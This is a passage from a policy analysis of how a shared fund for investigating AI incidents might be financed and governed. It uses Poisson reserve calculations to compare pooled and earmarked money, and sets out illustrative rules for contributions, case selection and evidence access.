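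METR does not accept money from AI companies, so the fund couldn't pay it directly under its present rules. An independent pool might make such money acceptable to investigators if Anthropic gave cash without earmarking it and had no part in choosing cases. METR would still have to decide whether the pool separated it enough from Anthropic.

The proposals differ in who controls the money as well as in who supplies it.

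| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would choose the cases | Pooled money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's testing body | Mostly AI companies | Not settled; intended to test the most powerful models | Probably |
| Licensed verifiers | Each developer | Each developer hires its verifier | No |
| Mutual insurer | Member AI companies | The insurer, with peer review | Yes |
| International reporting body | Not settled | Developers must report containment failures | Not settled |
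| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Not settled | No |

None of these is a dedicated common fund for AI incident response, and no such fund seems to have been announced by October 2026. Companies could have undisclosed arrangements.

### Why earmarks are costly for a reserve

Nobody can predict which kinds of incident will need investigating next year, so dividing a reserve among them in advance wastes money. Suppose incidents happen at random, six a year on average, and each costs $2 million to investigate. That cost is plausible because, at the rate METR's team used credits, a month on site would take $2 million in credits alone.

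If incidents are independent and their average rate is constant, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly n incidents is e^(−λ)λⁿ/n!, where λ is the yearly average. A common reserve of 20 can pay for ten. The chance of having no more than ten in a year is

e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2! + … + 6¹⁰/10!) ≈ 0.957

The reserve is therefore enough in about 96% of years.

Suppose donors earmark their money for four kinds of incident, such as cyberattacks, biological threats, fraud and loss of control over AI agents. Each kind averages 1.5 incidents a year, and each pot has 8, enough for four. Any one pot is enough in 98.1% of years, but all four are enough in only about 93% of years (0.981⁴). The four pots hold 32 in total, 60% more than the common reserve, but at least one of them runs short more often than the common reserve does.

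| Reserve | Total | Years in which it covers every incident |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 96% |
| Four pots of 5 | 20 | 43% |
| Four pots of 8 | 32 | 93% |
| Four pots of 10 | 40 | 98% |
| Common | 32 | More than 99.9% |
| Common 12, plus 2 earmarked for each kind | 20 | 95% |

When one kind of incident is unusually frequent in a year, the others usually are not, and money in the common reserve can go wherever it is needed. With four separate pots of 8, the fifth cyberattack in a year would go uninvestigated even if no other incidents had occurred and the other three pots still held 24 in total.

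Small earmarks do little harm, as the last row shows. If donors earmark 2 for each kind of incident and leave 12 unrestricted, the administrator can offset the earmarks by spending the earmarked money first. A safety fund could therefore let donors choose a kind of incident to support, as long as most of the reserve stayed unrestricted.

### When incidents are linked

The advantage of pooling depends on different kinds of incident having separate causes. Many companies may use the same model or software, so one flaw could cause incidents in several areas at once.

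In an extreme case, every flaw causes one incident of each of the four kinds. An average of 1.5 such flaws a year still causes six incidents a year, but they always arrive in groups of four. The common reserve of 20 can then cover only two complete groups, which is enough in 81% of years. The four pots of 8 can cover four groups, which is enough in 98% of years. A common reserve of 32, the same total as the four pots, would also be enough in 98% of years, so pooling no longer saves anything.

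Real incidents probably lie between these extremes. If they arrive in pairs that are unrelated to each other, with three pairs a year on average, the common reserve of 20 is enough in 92% of years. A fund would need to estimate how closely incidents are linked before setting its reserve, with few past incidents to learn from. Costs may rise more slowly than the number of incidents, because one investigation could find the cause of all four. But a single very large case can cost several times the average, which makes any reserve less safe than these figures indicate.

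### Illustrative rules for an incident fund

The following rules are one way to combine a common reserve with protection from its donors. They use the same figures as before, in millions of dollars.

Each AI developer pays in proportion to its revenue. If five developers have 50%, 25%, 15%, 6% and 4% of their combined revenue, they pay $10 million, $5 million, $3 million, $1.2 million and $800,000 to build the first reserve of $20 million. Nobody can earmark these payments. Philanthropists and governments can add money on the same condition, and the fund sells any donated shares at once. The formula should not charge a company extra for each incident it reports, because that would discourage reporting. A compulsory charge would prevent developers from opting out, but it needs legislation.

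CERF's storm triggers rely on independent measurements, but a trigger for AI incidents usually can't, so the fund should accept reports from the developer, a government agency or an organisation that suffered harm. If a report passes a short check, the fund releases $200,000 within a few days so that preliminary work can begin before the evidence disappears. Funding this work for twenty weak reports a year would cost $4 million, as much as two full investigations, so the check has to exclude trivial complaints.

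A panel then chooses which cases get the remaining $1.8 million. It includes no donors, and no employees or major shareholders of AI companies. Universities and scientific academies appoint its members for fixed terms, because companies that appointed the panel could influence its choices without sitting on it. The panel scores each case for the harm done, the chance of a repeat and what an investigation could add. It also publishes the scores of rejected cases, so that outsiders can check whether incidents at large donors need higher scores to be selected. It could also pick one minor incident at random each year to investigate, to learn about failures that attract no publicity.

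Contributors agree in advance to preserve the models and records involved in an incident, and to let investigators run the models and interview staff. They can ask for redactions to protect security or trade secrets, but an independent referee decides. These terms would address the consent problem in the METR investigation better than money could, because contributors accept them before knowing which incident they will apply to. The contract still wouldn't bind a developer that never joins, and a contributor might choose to break it and accept the penalty.

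Developers refill the reserve to $20 million every January under the same formula. After a year with six incidents, the fund has $8 million left, enough for four more. Without a refill, that would cover the following year's incidents only 29% of the time. The developers together pay $12 million in an average year, and the largest pays $6 million of that. If the reserve runs out before January, the fund requires an extra payment from all of them.

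The American nuclear industry has a precedent for such calls. In a blog post on insurance and AI liability, Reddy describes how every licensed operator owes an additional premium after a major accident at any plant, and argues that this gave operators a strong reason to monitor one another's safety. An AI fund's calls would be much smaller, because they would pay for investigations rather than damage, so they would probably create less of this pressure.

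Automatic payments matter most after a critical report. If the largest developer could leave the fund immediately, the other four would have to double their contributions to keep it the same size. The rules could require two years' notice, during which payments and access would continue, so that a company couldn't escape an investigation by resigning at the start of it.
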